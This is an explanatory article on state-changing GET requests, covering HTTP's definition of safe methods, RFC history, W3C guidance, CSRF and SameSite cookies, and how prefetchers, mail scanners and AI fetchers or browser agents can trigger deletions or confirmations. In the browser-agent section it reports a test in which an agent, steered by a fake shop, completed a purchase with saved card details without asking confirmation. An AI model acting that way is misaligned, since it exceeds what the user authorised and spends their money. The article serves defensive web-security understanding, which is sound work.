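# State-changing GET requests triggered by link prefetchers, email scanners and AI agents

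## How links, requests and automatic readers work

A state-changing GET request is a request for a web page that also makes the server do something the user would notice or be held responsible for, such as deleting a record, confirming an email address or ending a subscription. Browsers send a GET request when someone follows an ordinary link. HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange messages, classes GET as "safe", meaning that a client sending one isn't asking for anything to change. Search engines, browsers and mail filters rely on that rule when they open links nobody has clicked, but many sites break it. As a result, a Google product that loaded pages in advance caused data to be deleted in 2005, and login links have stopped working before their owners opened them. AI systems that read the web for their users now also open links on their own.

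### One click, from address to response

Take an invented site, tracker.example, where small teams keep lists of their projects. Beside each project's name sits a link with the label "Delete". In the source code of the page, the link for project 7 looks like this:

```
<a href="/projects/7/delete">Delete</a>
```

The label is there for the reader; the browser needs only the address in quotation marks. When Maria, a user who has signed in, clicks on the word, her browser connects to tracker.example and sends some lines of text:

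```
GET /projects/7/delete HTTP/1.1
Host: tracker.example
Cookie: session=k3Qz81
```

The first line gives the method (GET), the path and the protocol version. The second names the site, since one machine may serve many. The third contains the cookie the site uses to recognise Maria. A real browser also sends other lines, such as its make and preferred language, but the server can act on these three.

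On the server, a program that the site's developers wrote receives the text. It compares the path with a list of patterns, finds the one for deleting a project, and runs the function that the developers attached to it. The function looks up the session value, finds Maria's account, checks that she has the right to delete project 7, removes the project from the database and sends back a short response:

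```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: /projects
```

The code 302 directs the browser to another address, here the list of projects. The browser requests that page with a second GET, and Maria sees it load like any other page, with one project fewer on the list. Project 7 was deleted even though the request was a GET, because the function ran as soon as the path matched, and HTTP does not stop a developer from putting a database deletion behind a GET.

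### Forms and POST

Brocklehurst (2015), in *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, recalls that the early web gave people two main ways of making a request. Clicking a link meant that they wanted to see a document. Pressing a button to submit a form meant that they wanted the server to do something with what they had entered, and under the surface the browser usually sent a different method, POST. The developers of tracker.example could have built their delete control that way:

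```
<form method="post" action="/projects/7/delete">
  <button name="confirm" value="yes">Delete</button>
</form>
```

Pressing the button produces this request:

```
POST /projects/7/delete HTTP/1.1
Host: tracker.example
Cookie: session=k3Qz81
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Content-Length: 11

confirm=yes
```

The path is the same as before, but the method is now POST, and the form's data travels in a body below the blank line. If the developers attach the deleting function only to POST, the server answers a GET request for the same address with an error (code 405, "Method Not Allowed") and does not delete project 7. A program could then request every address on the page with GET without deleting anything.

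Forms can send GET requests as well as POST, as Brocklehurst notes, and search forms should use GET. A link can't send a POST request without JavaScript, the programming language that runs inside web pages. But a designer can make a button look like a link or a link look like a button, so Maria can't tell from looking at the word "Delete" which kind of request she is about to send.

### Query strings, cookies and tokens

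A GET request normally has no body, so any details have to go in the address. Developers usually put them in a query string, the part after a question mark, as in `/projects?status=open&page=2`. A query string can also hold a command, as in `/projects?id=7&do=delete`. Both addresses are a path followed by names and values, and only the code on the server determines what those names mean. A program might guess what "delete" does, but it would be less likely to guess the meaning of `/p?a=3&x=7`, which could be the same command on another site.

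Query strings also leak into access logs, the records that servers keep of requests. InfoQ (2026) lists these leaks among the reasons for QUERY, a new HTTP method. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines it as safe, like GET, but able to carry a request body. Ordinary links still send GET requests.

Maria's request includes a cookie line because HTTP by itself does not retain information from one request to the next. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, a reference page for developers, describes how a site uses cookies to recognize a signed-in user. The user sends a name and password, usually through a form. If they are correct, the server returns a cookie containing a session ID, which the browser stores. The browser then sends the cookie with each request to that site, and the server checks the ID before it answers. If the ID is valid, the server returns the personal version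 of the page. Otherwise, it returns a generic page or asks the user to sign in.

Maria's browser attaches the cookie automatically. Under the default setting that MDN describes, it does so even when she follows a link from another site. If a colleague sends her the address of the delete link and she opens it, the request includes her session cookie and the server deletes the project. A stranger with no account would see the sign-in page instead, because the request would have no session for the server to check.

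Other addresses contain the token that authorizes the request. Suppose tracker.example invites a new member by email, with a link to `/invites/accept?token=Vt8m2Xq4Lw`. The server generated this random token for the invitation and stored it, and it accepts the invitation when a request arrives with a matching token. It doesn't require a cookie, because the new member has no account yet. The server treats whoever requests the address as the person invited, so any program that has the address can accept the invitation, whereas the delete link works only if the request comes with the session of someone entitled to delete the project. Many sites cancel the token after its first use, which makes the address a one-time link. Logins by email, password resets and checks of a new email address often work this way.

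### The "Are you sure?" box

Developers who worry about accidental deletions often add a little JavaScript to the link:

```
<a href="/projects/7/delete"
   onclick="return confirm('Are you sure?')">Delete</a>
```

According to W3C's *User prompts* (2012), a section of the technical definition of web pages, `confirm` displays a box with OK and Cancel buttons, waits for the user, and returns "true" for OK and "false" for Cancel. If Maria clicks Cancel, the browser sends nothing. If she clicks OK, it sends the same GET request as before, which contains no record of the question or her answer.

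The confirmation happens entirely in Maria's browser, and only when someone clicks the link on that page. If she types the address into the address bar or opens it from a bookmark, no script runs and no box appears. The same is true when a program reads the page's source, picks out `/projects/7/delete` and requests it. The server deletes the project at once, because the developers put the confirmation only in the page and the server doesn't require it. Developers can easily miss this mistake if they test the site by clicking, because they see the box every time.

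With a confirmation page, the server answers the GET with a form and changes nothing. It performs the deletion only when it receives the POST that the form's button sends. Every visitor gets the confirmation page, including one that doesn't run scripts.

### Programs that open links unasked

A search crawler collects pages for a search engine by requesting the links it finds on pages it has already read, so anyone who publishes a link can bring a crawler to it. According to Google's *Fix Search-related JavaScript problems*, the company's crawler, Googlebot, runs the JavaScript on a page but clears its cookies between page loads. It never reaches Maria's delete link, which only signed-in users see. Martin Splitt of Google told site owners that "Googlebot does not click on buttons", and Search Engine Journal's *Googlebot Doesn’t Click On Buttons* reports that his reason was the computing power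 it would take. Besides GET requests, Google's crawlers also send POST requests, as http.dev's *HTTP Methods* notes, and scripts that run while the crawler renders a page set off a small share of requests (under 1.5%) with rarer methods, including DELETE.

Prefetchers run inside the browser and load the page behind a link before the user clicks it, to save waiting time. In the current mechanism, Speculation Rules, a site's developers write rules for which links the browser may load early. MDN's *Speculation Rules API* describes a prefetch as a single GET that downloads the page but does not run its scripts until the user visits. The browser prefetches a link to another site only if the user has no cookies there. That restriction does not apply to links within a site, and MDN warns developers not to prefetch URLs that sign the user out, add goods to a cart or cause the server to text a login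 code. Google's *Guide to implementing speculation rules for more complex sites* (2025) shows how to exclude `/logout` by name. *Speculation Rules changed my mind about prefetching* says that browsers acting without such rules load only very likely destinations, such as the suggestion in the address bar, and do not prefetch arbitrary links on a page.

Mail scanners open links to check for fraud or malicious software, so the sender of a message decides what the scanner will open. Microsoft says its scanner, Safe Links, checks addresses before delivering a message and again when the recipient clicks. It also "detonates" addresses without an established reputation, which means opening them in isolation in the background. Such a scanner runs on the security company's machines, without the cookies in the recipient's browser, so it would only get the sign-in page if it opened the delete link. Opening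 the invitation link, however, would add a new member to the project. Some scanners also run the scripts on a page, and a script can submit a form without anyone pressing a button.

When someone pastes an address into a chat or a social network, the service often uses a link-preview bot to request the page and build a card with its title and a picture. The bot generally works without the user's login and does not need to press buttons, but it too can use up a token.

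### Fetch tools and browser agents

AI systems open links in two ways, though systems of both kinds are often called "agents". With a fetch tool, a language model supplies an address, and software sends the request and returns the content to the model as text. A browser agent operates a web browser. *GapLeak* (2026), a study of privacy in web agents, similarly distinguishes assistants that mainly retrieve and summarise pages from agents that click buttons, fill in forms and submit data.

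Fetch tools already generate a good deal of traffic. Page fetches prompted by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold during 2025, according to figures from the network company Cloudflare cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues also set up two websites, asked several AI companies' search services about pages on them, and logged every request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers typically sent one request for the page per question, while xAI's sent six. When the server returned an internal error, OpenAI's fetcher retried, sending three to eight requests in total. One question can therefore cause a fetcher to open the same link several times.

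None of the services read content that appears only after JavaScript has run, so a confirmation box is unlikely to appear in a fetch. Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one user's question from a copy of a page fetched for another. Sharing copies would expose private pages if the fetches carried anyone's login, so they presumably carry none. A site also can't rely on robots.txt, the file in which sites state what crawlers may read, to keep these tools away from certain addresses. Anthropic's fetcher consulted the file, but the researchers saw no sign that OpenAI's or xAI's did.

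A browser agent works in a loop. Software describes the current page to the model, the model returns an action, and the software carries it out in the browser, after which the loop repeats or ends (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025, *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*). Whether the agent has the user's cookies depends on which browser it controls. Of the eight agents tested in that paper, ChatGPT Agent used a browser in the cloud, Perplexity's Comet was itself a browser meant to replace the user's default one, and Browser Use opened the user's own copy of Chrome under a separate profile, without the user's browsing history or saved passwords. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, says that agents often work in sessions where the user is already logged in. He cites a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled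 in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation.

Ukani and colleagues list clicking a link and navigating to a new page as separate actions. On tracker.example, clicking "Delete" runs the script that shows the confirmation box, but an agent that reads the address in the page's source and goes straight to it bypasses the box. If that agent has Maria's session, its request deletes project 7.

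| Program | Who or what chooses the link | Carries the user's cookies? | Can press buttons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | Its own software, from links on pages it has read | No | No, but it may run page scripts |
| Prefetcher | The site's rules, or the browser | Yes, within the same site | No |
| Mail scanner | The sender of the message | No | Rarely; some run scripts that can submit a form |
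| Link-preview bot | Whoever posts the link | Generally no | No |
| AI fetch tool | The model, or a user who supplies the address | Usually no | No |
| Browser agent | The model, while working on the user's task | Often, depending on the browser it drives | Yes |

Suppose Maria is reading about project 6 when her browser prefetches `/projects/7/delete` and sends her cookie with the request. The server matches the path and runs the function its developers attached to it, which deletes project 7. Maria did not ask for the deletion, but the browser and the server both worked as designed.

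## What HTTP means by a "safe" request

Maria's browser could not have known that a request for `/projects/7/delete` would delete a project. Its developers relied on the rule that GET is a safe method, but that rule describes what the client asks for, not what the server does. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains HTTP, publishes its standards in a numbered series called RFCs. The current definition of a safe method is in RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022). *HTTP Semantics* calls a method safe if its "defined semantics are essentially read-only", meaning that "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. State is whatever the server keeps, such as records, accounts and settings. Reasonable use of a safe method is also not expected to cause harm, loss of property or unusual burden.

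GET is still safe when a server doesn't meet these expectations, so a "safe" request can have side effects and even cause harm. Fielding and colleagues add that their definition doesn't prevent a developer from attaching harmful or state-changing behaviour to a safe method. In their view, the client is not accountable for that behaviour because it did not request it. For example, most servers write a line to a log file after every request, and a request is still safe if its log line fills the disk and crashes the server.

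The definition takes this unusual form because HTTP hides a server's workings from its clients. An address may lead to a file, a database or a gateway to another system, but the client sees only the messages that come back. Fielding and colleagues conclude that they can define only the form of the messages, the intent they express and the behaviour expected of recipients, not what happens behind the interface.

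RFC 9110 lists four safe methods. GET retrieves a page, HEAD retrieves the same response without the page, OPTIONS retrieves the ways a client may use an address, and TRACE echoes the request back for testing. The stated purpose of the category is to let crawlers and prefetchers work "without fear of causing harm". It also lets a browser restrict the automatic use of other methods when handling untrusted content.

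### Safe, idempotent and cacheable

A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. This matters when a connection breaks before the response arrives, because the client can't tell whether the server acted. If the method is idempotent, the client can send the request again without changing the intended effect. POST is not defined as idempotent, so the client should not resend a POST request automatically unless it knows that this particular request is idempotent or that the server never applied the first one.

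A request can be idempotent without being safe. An example is DELETE, the HTTP method for removing something. If a program sends DELETE for project 7 twice, the result on the server is the same as if it had sent the request once, and project 7 is gone. The second response may be an error, but the intended effect is the same. DELETE is therefore idempotent, but it isn't safe, because it removes something. Maria's delete link behaves the same way even though it uses GET, so ten prefetches do no more damage than one.

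Suppose that tracker.example also has a link to `/projects/7/copy`, which duplicates the project. Each GET request for that address changes the server's state by adding another copy. If the server made the copy but then failed while building its response, a fetch tool that retries after errors, as OpenAI's did in the tests by Chen and colleagues, could create several copies. The IETF's *Building Protocols with HTTP* (2022), a guide for people who design services on top of HTTP, cites such retries as a reason why a GET should not change an application's state.

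People have long confused "safe" with "idempotent". Connolly (2002), in *DRAFT Findings on when to use GET to make resources addressable*, complained that the HTML specification told authors to use GET for forms that were "idempotent (i.e., causes no side-effects)", and that this misuse went back to HTML 2.0. Connolly had already noted in 1999 that what people used to wrongly call idempotent was now called "safe". The same confusion appeared in *RFC 2616, side effects, and idempotence*, a 2002 thread among developers of the web software Zope, where RDM argued that a GET could write to the database on its first visit, since later visits would change nothing more. A reply pointed out that this addressed only idempotence, while the standard lists safety as a separate property.

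Cacheability is a third property. A cache stores earlier responses and may use them to answer new requests without contacting the server. GET responses are cacheable by default. OPTIONS and TRACE are safe, but caches may not reuse their responses. POST is potentially unsafe, but under narrow conditions a cache may keep its response and use it to answer a later GET. Caches may also reuse responses to the newer QUERY method, which RFC 10008 defines as safe even though the server may create further resources to hold the results.

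| Method | What the client asks for | Safe? | Idempotent? | Cacheable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET | The current content at an address | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HEAD | The same response without the content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OPTIONS | The ways of using an address | Yes | Yes | No |
| TRACE | An echo of the request | Yes | Yes | No |
| QUERY | The result of a query sent in the body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
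| POST | Processing of the data in the body | No | No | Under narrow conditions |
| PUT | Replacement of the content with the data in the body | No | Yes | No |
| DELETE | Removal of what is at the address | No | Yes | No |

Each entry describes the method as the standard defines it. If a developer uses GET for a deletion, GET's classification doesn't change, and caches, browsers and crawlers will still treat the address as described in the first row.

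### From "should never" to "MUST"

RFC 1945, the 1996 description of HTTP/1.0 reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, records an established convention that GET and HEAD "should never have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval". It acknowledges that nobody can ensure a server produces no side effects, and that some sites "consider that a feature", but says the important point is that the user did not request the side effects and so cannot be accountable for them. RFC 2068, the first standard for HTTP/1.1, repeated the passage almost unchanged in 1997.

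Some developers took the convention lightly even then. On the IETF's HTTP mailing list, Mike Meyer wrote that he routinely built applications for a "captive audience" in which repeating a GET had further effects. Fielding (1996), one of HTTP's main authors, replied that Meyer was violating the protocol and accepting personal responsibility for any resulting loss of property, whether caused by a user's misunderstanding or by "normal automated processes". Fielding traced the passage to the original HTTP/1.0 discussion document by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and explained its tone: "It sounds like legalese precisely because it is legalese".

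The 1999 revision, RFC 2616, changed "should never" to "SHOULD NOT" (Fielding, *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*). IETF standards give a few capitalised words fixed meanings. MUST NOT is an absolute prohibition, while SHOULD NOT allows exceptions for developers who have a good reason and have weighed the consequences. The Zope reply that separated safety from idempotence also pointed out that the standard contained no MUST on the subject, and concluded that Zope did not violate it. Bicking's *GWA and RFC 2616* notes that people went "back and forth" over the same clause in the 2005 quarrel about Google's accelerator.

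The next revision, in 2014, closed much of the gap. RFC 7231, which Fielding edited, says that if parameters in an address select an action, the resource owner (whoever controls what the address does) is responsible for making that action fit the request method. Its example is content-editing software with addresses such as `page?do=delete`. If the purpose of such an address is to perform an unsafe action, the owner "MUST disable or disallow that action" for requests that use a safe method. This requirement was new to the standard in 2014, as the 1999 chapter on methods has no counterpart to it. RFC 9110 repeated it almost word for word in 2022.

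The developers of tracker.example can easily follow this rule by attaching the delete function to POST instead of GET. But the IETF does not enforce the rule, and a site that breaks it works normally in every browser until a program opens a link that changes data.

RFC 7231, published in 2014, also changed the definition. The older versions describe what GET should "have the significance" of doing, but don't specify whose view of the significance counts. RFC 7231 bases the definition on what the client requests and expects. In the sentence about accountability, it changes "the user did not request" to "the client did not request". The new wording plainly covers a crawler, which may have no user behind any given request.

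### The W3C finding on links and obligations

The Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, works out principles for the web as a whole. *URIs, Addressability, and the use of HTTP GET and POST* (Jacobs, 2004) sets out the group's position on this question, which rests on two principles: every important resource should have its own address, and "agents do not incur obligations by following links". An agent may be a person or a piece of software.

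The first principle supports using GET widely. Jacobs describes a customer, Dan, who looks up his new phone by catalogue number on the manufacturer's site. The search uses POST, so the result has no address of its own, and Dan can't bookmark it or send a link to colleagues who might buy the same phone. A developer who used POST for everything to avoid the danger of state-changing GETs would create this problem on every page.

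Jacobs then gives a test for choosing between GET and POST. GET suits an interaction that is "more like a question", such as a search or a lookup. POST suits an interaction that is more like an order, that changes something in a way the user would perceive, or whose results the user is accountable for. This test goes further than the definition in the RFCs by specifying which kinds of change matter.

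The finding's main example is a mailing list. A user sends a message asking to join, and the list software replies with an email containing a link, to check that the request is genuine. Jacobs compares two designs for what happens next. In the first, the link leads to a page with a form and a "Confirm" button, and the software adds the subscription only after the user presses the button and the browser sends a POST. In the second, which Jacobs labels incorrect, the user follows the link, the software adds the subscription in response to that GET, and the user reads that it is already confirmed.

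Jacobs next supposes that the user's mail program prefetches linked pages to speed up reading. Under the first design, the program downloads a form, but the subscription isn't confirmed because nobody has pressed the button. Under the second, the prefetch confirms the subscription without the user's knowledge or consent. Jacobs blames the server, since the mail program is free to follow links without incurring obligations. The example had already appeared in Connolly's 2002 draft for the W3C, three years before Google's accelerator made such accidents famous.

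The same reasoning rules out notices that tell readers they accept terms "by following the link". Jacobs observes that anyone can publish another link to the same page, and the people who follow it may never have seen the notice. A site that wants an obligation, such as a promise of confidentiality, should obtain it in a separate step. The server refuses the first request and offers an application form. The reader agrees to the terms in a POST, or by fax or letter, and the server issues credentials. The reader then repeats the request with the credentials attached. Jacobs allows that someone who has signed a contract may legitimately incur an obligation by following a link if the contract provides for it, in which case the obligation comes from the signature rather than the GET.

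### Counters, advertisements, logouts and locks

A page that displays its number of visitors changes the server's state with every view. Jacobs judges it safe because visitors commit themselves to nothing by adding one to the count. Mendelsohn (2003) had disagreed the year before, in an exchange with Jacobs titled *Updated finding*. He thought the resource owner should decide which operations are safe. In his view, if an owner wants a visit to have a consequence, such as a reliable count of clicks or a record of who looked up sensitive data, the operation is unsafe whether or not it affects the user. He recommended POST for such cases. He also thought the draft mixed "apples and oranges" by defining GET in terms of the user's obligations and POST in terms of changes to a resource.

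The practical part of the objection is sound. GET counts can be too low because caches answer some requests without contacting the server, or too high because prefetchers load pages that nobody reads. An owner who needs an exact count therefore has a reason to choose POST. But this doesn't make the counting page unsafe in the RFC's sense, because a visitor who asks for the page hasn't asked the server to add to the total. Mendelsohn's complaint about obligations and changes of state is stronger against the W3C's formula than against the current RFC wording, which defines safety in terms of state changes the client requests and leaves obligation out of the definition.

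Clicks on paid advertisements are harder to call safe, because they cost the advertiser money. Fielding and colleagues still give following an advertisement as an example of a safe request, though it will often have the side effect of charging the advertiser's account. The person who clicks owes nothing, and the advertiser is charged the same for a click by a program with no interest in the product, unless the advertising company detects it and cancels the charge. On Mendelsohn's view, the click should be a POST, since the arrangement exists to count it.

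Neither the RFCs nor the W3C finding discusses logout links, but both tests clearly imply that a site should require POST for them. An address such as `/logout` exists to end a session, and the user will notice when it does. POST is the right method even though a logout is idempotent, does little harm and takes a minute to reverse. Those facts may explain why developers so often use a plain link for it, and why Google and MDN have to warn site owners not to let browsers prefetch the address.

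Records that lock when someone reads them are the hardest to classify. Suppose an insurer's claims system locks each claim to the person who opens it, so that two employees can't edit it at once. If an employee requests `/claims/12` only to read the claim, the server adds the lock on its own. The request is safe by definition, and the employee isn't accountable for locking a colleague out. The purpose of `/claims/12/edit` is arguably to take the lock, in which case the owner must refuse a GET. The database changes in the same way both times, but the classification depends on the purpose of the address, which a client can only guess from its spelling.

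An indexing program that read every claim in that system would lock them all, and under the first description nobody would have broken the rule about methods. Whoever ran the program might still have to ask whether reading every claim was "reasonable use", which the standard does not define. The insurer can avoid the problem by displaying the claim in response to a GET and locking it only when the employee presses an "Edit" button that sends a POST. Some writes can stay in a GET. In the Zope developer's example, the first visit makes the server set up an internal record, which passes both tests as long as no user would notice the difference.

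### The argument about responsibility

The sentence on accountability, which has survived in some form since 1996, compresses an argument. Written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A client that sends a GET asks only to retrieve something.
2. Before it sends the request, the client can't find out what the server will do in response.
3. The resource owner decides what the server does, and could have required another method.
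4. Responsibility for an effect that the client neither requested nor could foresee lies with whoever chose to attach it.
5. So if a GET deletes a project, the resource owner is responsible, and the client and its user are not.

The first premise is true by definition if "asks" refers to the method, but it is less convincing when applied to people. Suppose Maria clicks "Delete", reads the question in the confirmation box and presses OK. Her browser sends the same GET a prefetcher would have sent, but she could hardly claim she hadn't asked for the deletion. The argument excuses the prefetcher, which had only an address to go on, but not a person who read the label and intended the action, or an attacker who sends a GET because he knows what the server will do.

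Participants in the work on HTTP disagreed about the second premise. Fielding insisted in 1996 that the client must know whether a request is safe before sending it, that the method name is how HTTP conveys this, and that a notice in the response "would be too late". Masinter recalled in April 2002 that the working group had discussed the matter at length and decided that the server, rather than the method, ultimately determines whether a request is safe. An experimental proposal, RFC 2310, would have let servers declare in a response that a request was safe, and Masinter noted that most of the uses people had in mind needed the information only afterwards. Such a declaration is enough for a browser deciding whether it may repeat a POST, but it doesn't help a prefetcher, because the danger is in the first request. In a later discussion on the same list, Rose (2017) read the standard much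 as Fielding had, taking it to mean that the client alone must make the judgement, presumably because it can't see what the server is doing.

The premise is also weaker when a program's developers have seen `do=delete` in an address, because they can then foresee a deletion, whatever the method. Early versions of the standard also included a reminder to client developers that their software represents the user and should let the user be aware of actions with unexpected significance. RFC 9110 keeps a narrower requirement that a browser should distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it offers actions to a user.

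The third premise holds for nearly any site, since a form with a button is enough to make an action require POST. The fourth is a moral judgement that a protocol can't settle, but it is reasonable here because only the site's owner both knows what the address does and can change it. That judgement doesn't bind a court or an employer, and a user who has lost data may care less about the HTTP method than about which company's product opened the link.

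Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only about who is to blame. No premise states that owners obey the rule, and RFC 9110 anticipates that some won't. Directly after the MUST, it warns of "unfortunate side effects" when automated processes send a GET to every address they find and an owner has failed to comply. During work on the W3C finding, somebody proposed adding that systems should not rely on GET being safe. Masinter (2002) replied that GET's expected behavior was a separate topic from when to use it, and that the HTTP standard already covered it. The 2004 finding does not contain the warning, but O'Reilly's handbook *HTTP: The Definitive Guide* cautions that a safe method may still cause an action, because that is up to the site's developers.

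HTTP's definition of "safe" isn't enough to predict whether a program will change something by opening links. That depends on how many links change something when a program opens them, and on whether the program has the cookie or token that makes the change possible. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one link in a thousand changes something when opened. A program that opens a thousand links at random then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of changing something at least once. If the figure is one in a million, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The person who runs the program would want to know which figure is closer to the truth, but the argument about responsibility has the same conclusion in both cases.

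## Why and how often real sites change data on GET

Security researchers have found that about one in ten state-changing requests on popular sites uses GET. The share of links that change something when a program opens them is probably much smaller, but no study has settled whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. One in ten is still high for a practice that the HTTP standard forbids, and developers have had practical reasons for it.

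### Why developers put actions behind links

Without a script, an action that uses POST needs a form rather than a link. In *A thought*, a 2005 post to the mailing list of the WHATWG, a group that develops HTML, Bicking explained why developers avoided forms. HTML doesn't allow one form inside another. If the project list on tracker.example is a form, with a checkbox in every row and a button that archives the selected projects, the developers can't put a separate delete form in each row. The only workaround Bicking could offer was a script that submits a form elsewhere on the page. Browsers also start a form on a new line by default, which breaks up a row of small controls. HTML has since gained an attribute, `formaction`, that lets a button send its form's data to a different address, so the ban on nesting is now a weaker reason to avoid POST.

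Henri Sivonen had objected in the same exchange that a control that changes something should look different from a link, because people expect links to be harmless. Bicking answered that some changes hardly deserve a warning. A link that moves an item up a list does no real damage when a person clicks it, though it causes trouble if a program follows it unasked. He called such links "extremely common" and said that most web developers used them, including Google's, but he gave no count. Nine years earlier, Fielding had acknowledged that most browsers gave authors no way to choose the method of an ordinary link, but held that this "does not modify the intentions of the protocol".

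Email leaves a sender with even less choice, because mail programs generally don't run scripts and many disable forms. A link is the only control that works for nearly every recipient. *A preliminary study on the adoption and effectiveness of SameSite cookies* (Compagna, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) describes how sites normally validate new accounts through an emailed link. Developers can still put a confirmation page behind the link, but the user then has to click a second time, and some users won't.

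### Server code that accepts either method

Some state-changing GETs exist without anyone having intended them. The developers build a proper POST form, but the code behind it responds to GET as well. Take a script at `/delete.php`, written in the server language PHP:

```
$id = $_REQUEST['id'];
delete_project($id);
```

PHP runs a script for any HTTP method, and `$_REQUEST` combines values from the query string and the form's body. A delete script that reads the ID from `$_REQUEST` without checking the method will delete project 7 when Maria presses the button on the form, and also when a program sends a GET for `/delete.php?id=7`.

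*When POST Becomes GET* (Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo, 2026) compares how easily a form's POST can work as a GET in PHP and the main web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites. The address has to accept GET, and the code has to look for its values in the query string as well as the body. Plain PHP meets both conditions by default. Spring (for Java) and ASP.NET Core (for C#) accept every method at an address if the developer doesn't name one when declaring it. In Rails, Flask and Laravel, the developer has to allow both methods explicitly. Django, a Python framework, accepts any method by default but keeps query-string and body values separate, so code that looks for a project number in the body won't find it in a GET. That wouldn't protect Maria's project, because the number is in the path, `/projects/7/delete`.

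Developers who learned on such tools had little reason to notice the difference. Nottingham (2002) quotes Joshua Allen of Microsoft as writing that a developer who picks GET for a form "has no idea that it should be idempotent", because the choice was irrelevant on most server platforms. Allen believed that caches and crawlers therefore treated every address with a query string as suspect. Nottingham replied that his experience was "completely different".

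RFC 2616, the HTTP standard of the time, gave Allen some support. It advises against actions on GET, but its chapter on caching notes that some applications have traditionally used GET with query strings for "operations with significant side effects". It therefore forbids caches to treat a stored response to such an address as fresh unless the server has given an explicit expiry time. Without that rule, a cache might have answered Maria's second request for `/projects?id=7&do=copy` from its store, and the server would never have made the second copy. The rule did not protect sites from programs that sent extra requests.

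RFC 2068, the 1997 version, already contained the same wording, which Connected's *Side Effects of GET* reproduces. The habit behind it was older. In January 1996 Rizzo quoted another participant on the IETF's HTTP list, who thought a ban on side effects would be hard to legislate because forms could use GET. The participant believed this was why caches typically didn't store responses to addresses with a question mark. Connolly (2004) suggested to the W3C's architecture group that the exception might be worth noting beside its statement that GET is safe.

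### Cross-site request forgery and the SameSite rule

State-changing GETs also make a site easier to attack. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), another party causes a user's browser to send a request that the target site accepts as the user's own. Pellegrino, Johns and colleagues (2017), in *Deemon*, set out three conditions for it. The request must change something relevant to security, the attacker must know every value in it, and the site must process it under the victim's login. Maria's delete link meets all three. An attacker who guesses the project number can put this line on a page of his own:

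```
<img src="https://tracker.example/projects/7/delete">
```

When Maria visits the attacker's page, her browser requests the address to display a picture. Until 2020, the major browsers would have attached her session cookie by default, and tracker.example would have deleted the project even though the attacker couldn't read the response.

Using POST doesn't prevent the attack by itself, since a script on the attacker's page can submit a hidden form to tracker.example. The usual defence is an anti-CSRF token, an unpredictable value that the server puts into its own forms and checks on submission. The attacker's page can't read the token, so it can't produce a valid request. But Golinelli and colleagues point out that frameworks typically check tokens only on unsafe methods, such as POST, and exempt GET.

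Browsers now have their own defence, a cookie attribute called SameSite that a site can set to control whether the browser sends the cookie with requests that start on another site. If the site sets no value, the browser applies Lax, according to web.dev's *SameSite cookies explained*. Under Lax, a request from another site carries the cookie only if it uses a safe method and is a top-level navigation, meaning it loads a new page in the window or tab itself. The table follows the list in Khodayari and Pellegrino (2022), *The State of the SameSite*.

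| What happens on the other site | None | Lax | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user clicks a link | Cookie sent | Cookie sent | Not sent |
| A script opens the address in a new window | Cookie sent | Cookie sent | Not sent |
| The user submits a GET form | Cookie sent | Cookie sent | Not sent |
| The user or a script submits a POST form | Cookie sent | Not sent, with one exception | Not sent |
| The page loads the address as an image or in a frame | Cookie sent | Not sent | Not sent |

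Chromium's *SameSite Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that Chrome makes an exception for cookies that are Lax only by default. Chrome still sends these cookies with a top-level POST if they are no more than two minutes old, because some sign-in services depend on it. Chrome made Lax the default in 2020. When Khodayari and Pellegrino tested 14 browsers in 2021, Firefox and Safari still defaulted to None.

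Lax stops the image attack and, apart from those two minutes, the hidden POST form. It doesn't stop an attacker who persuades Maria to click a link to `/projects/7/delete`, or whose page opens that address in a new window. Strict would, but then Maria would appear to be signed out whenever she followed a colleague's link to tracker.example from another site. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026) allows this gap because it relies on HTTP's definition of safe methods, and it takes its list of those methods directly from the HTTP standard. The IESG (2025), the IETF's steering group, approved the specification with the safe-method condition in it. When Maria follows a link from a stranger's page and her browser sends her cookie, her protection depends on the site's developers having kept actions off GET.

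A newer defence has the same weakness. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) examines policies that servers can build on Fetch Metadata, a set of headers in which browsers record where a request came from. One policy allows navigations from other sites, so it also allows state-changing GETs. The paper excludes these requests from its formal definition of CSRF because they break the HTTP standard, but it cites an estimate that they make up around 10% of state-changing operations on popular sites.

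### How many state-changing requests use GET

Estimates like that one are difficult to make because the response to a request often doesn't show whether the server stored anything. Pellegrino and colleagues avoided this problem by running ten open-source applications on their own machines and recording the database operations. Outsiders can't record these operations on a live site such as PayPal, so studies of live sites depend on human judgement or on clues in the page.

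For *Mitch* (2019), Calzavara, Conti and colleagues opened accounts on 60 popular sites, signed in, and clicked on controls that seemed likely to change something, such as a "like" button or a profile setting, while a browser extension logged the requests. Two of the researchers judged which requests were sensitive, meaning that the request made a security-relevant change under the user's login and the change was visible in the browser. They left out the few requests on which they disagreed.

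Compagna and colleagues took a copy of that collection, covering 51 of the sites, and added requests from 23 sites they had examined themselves. They write in their introduction that around 14% of state-changing requests use GET, but that figure also includes cross-site requests that use other methods. In their detailed results, GET alone accounts for 126 of 991 requests, or 12.7%. About 30% of the GETs in the older collection were logouts, and without them GET's share of that collection falls from 13% to just under 10%.

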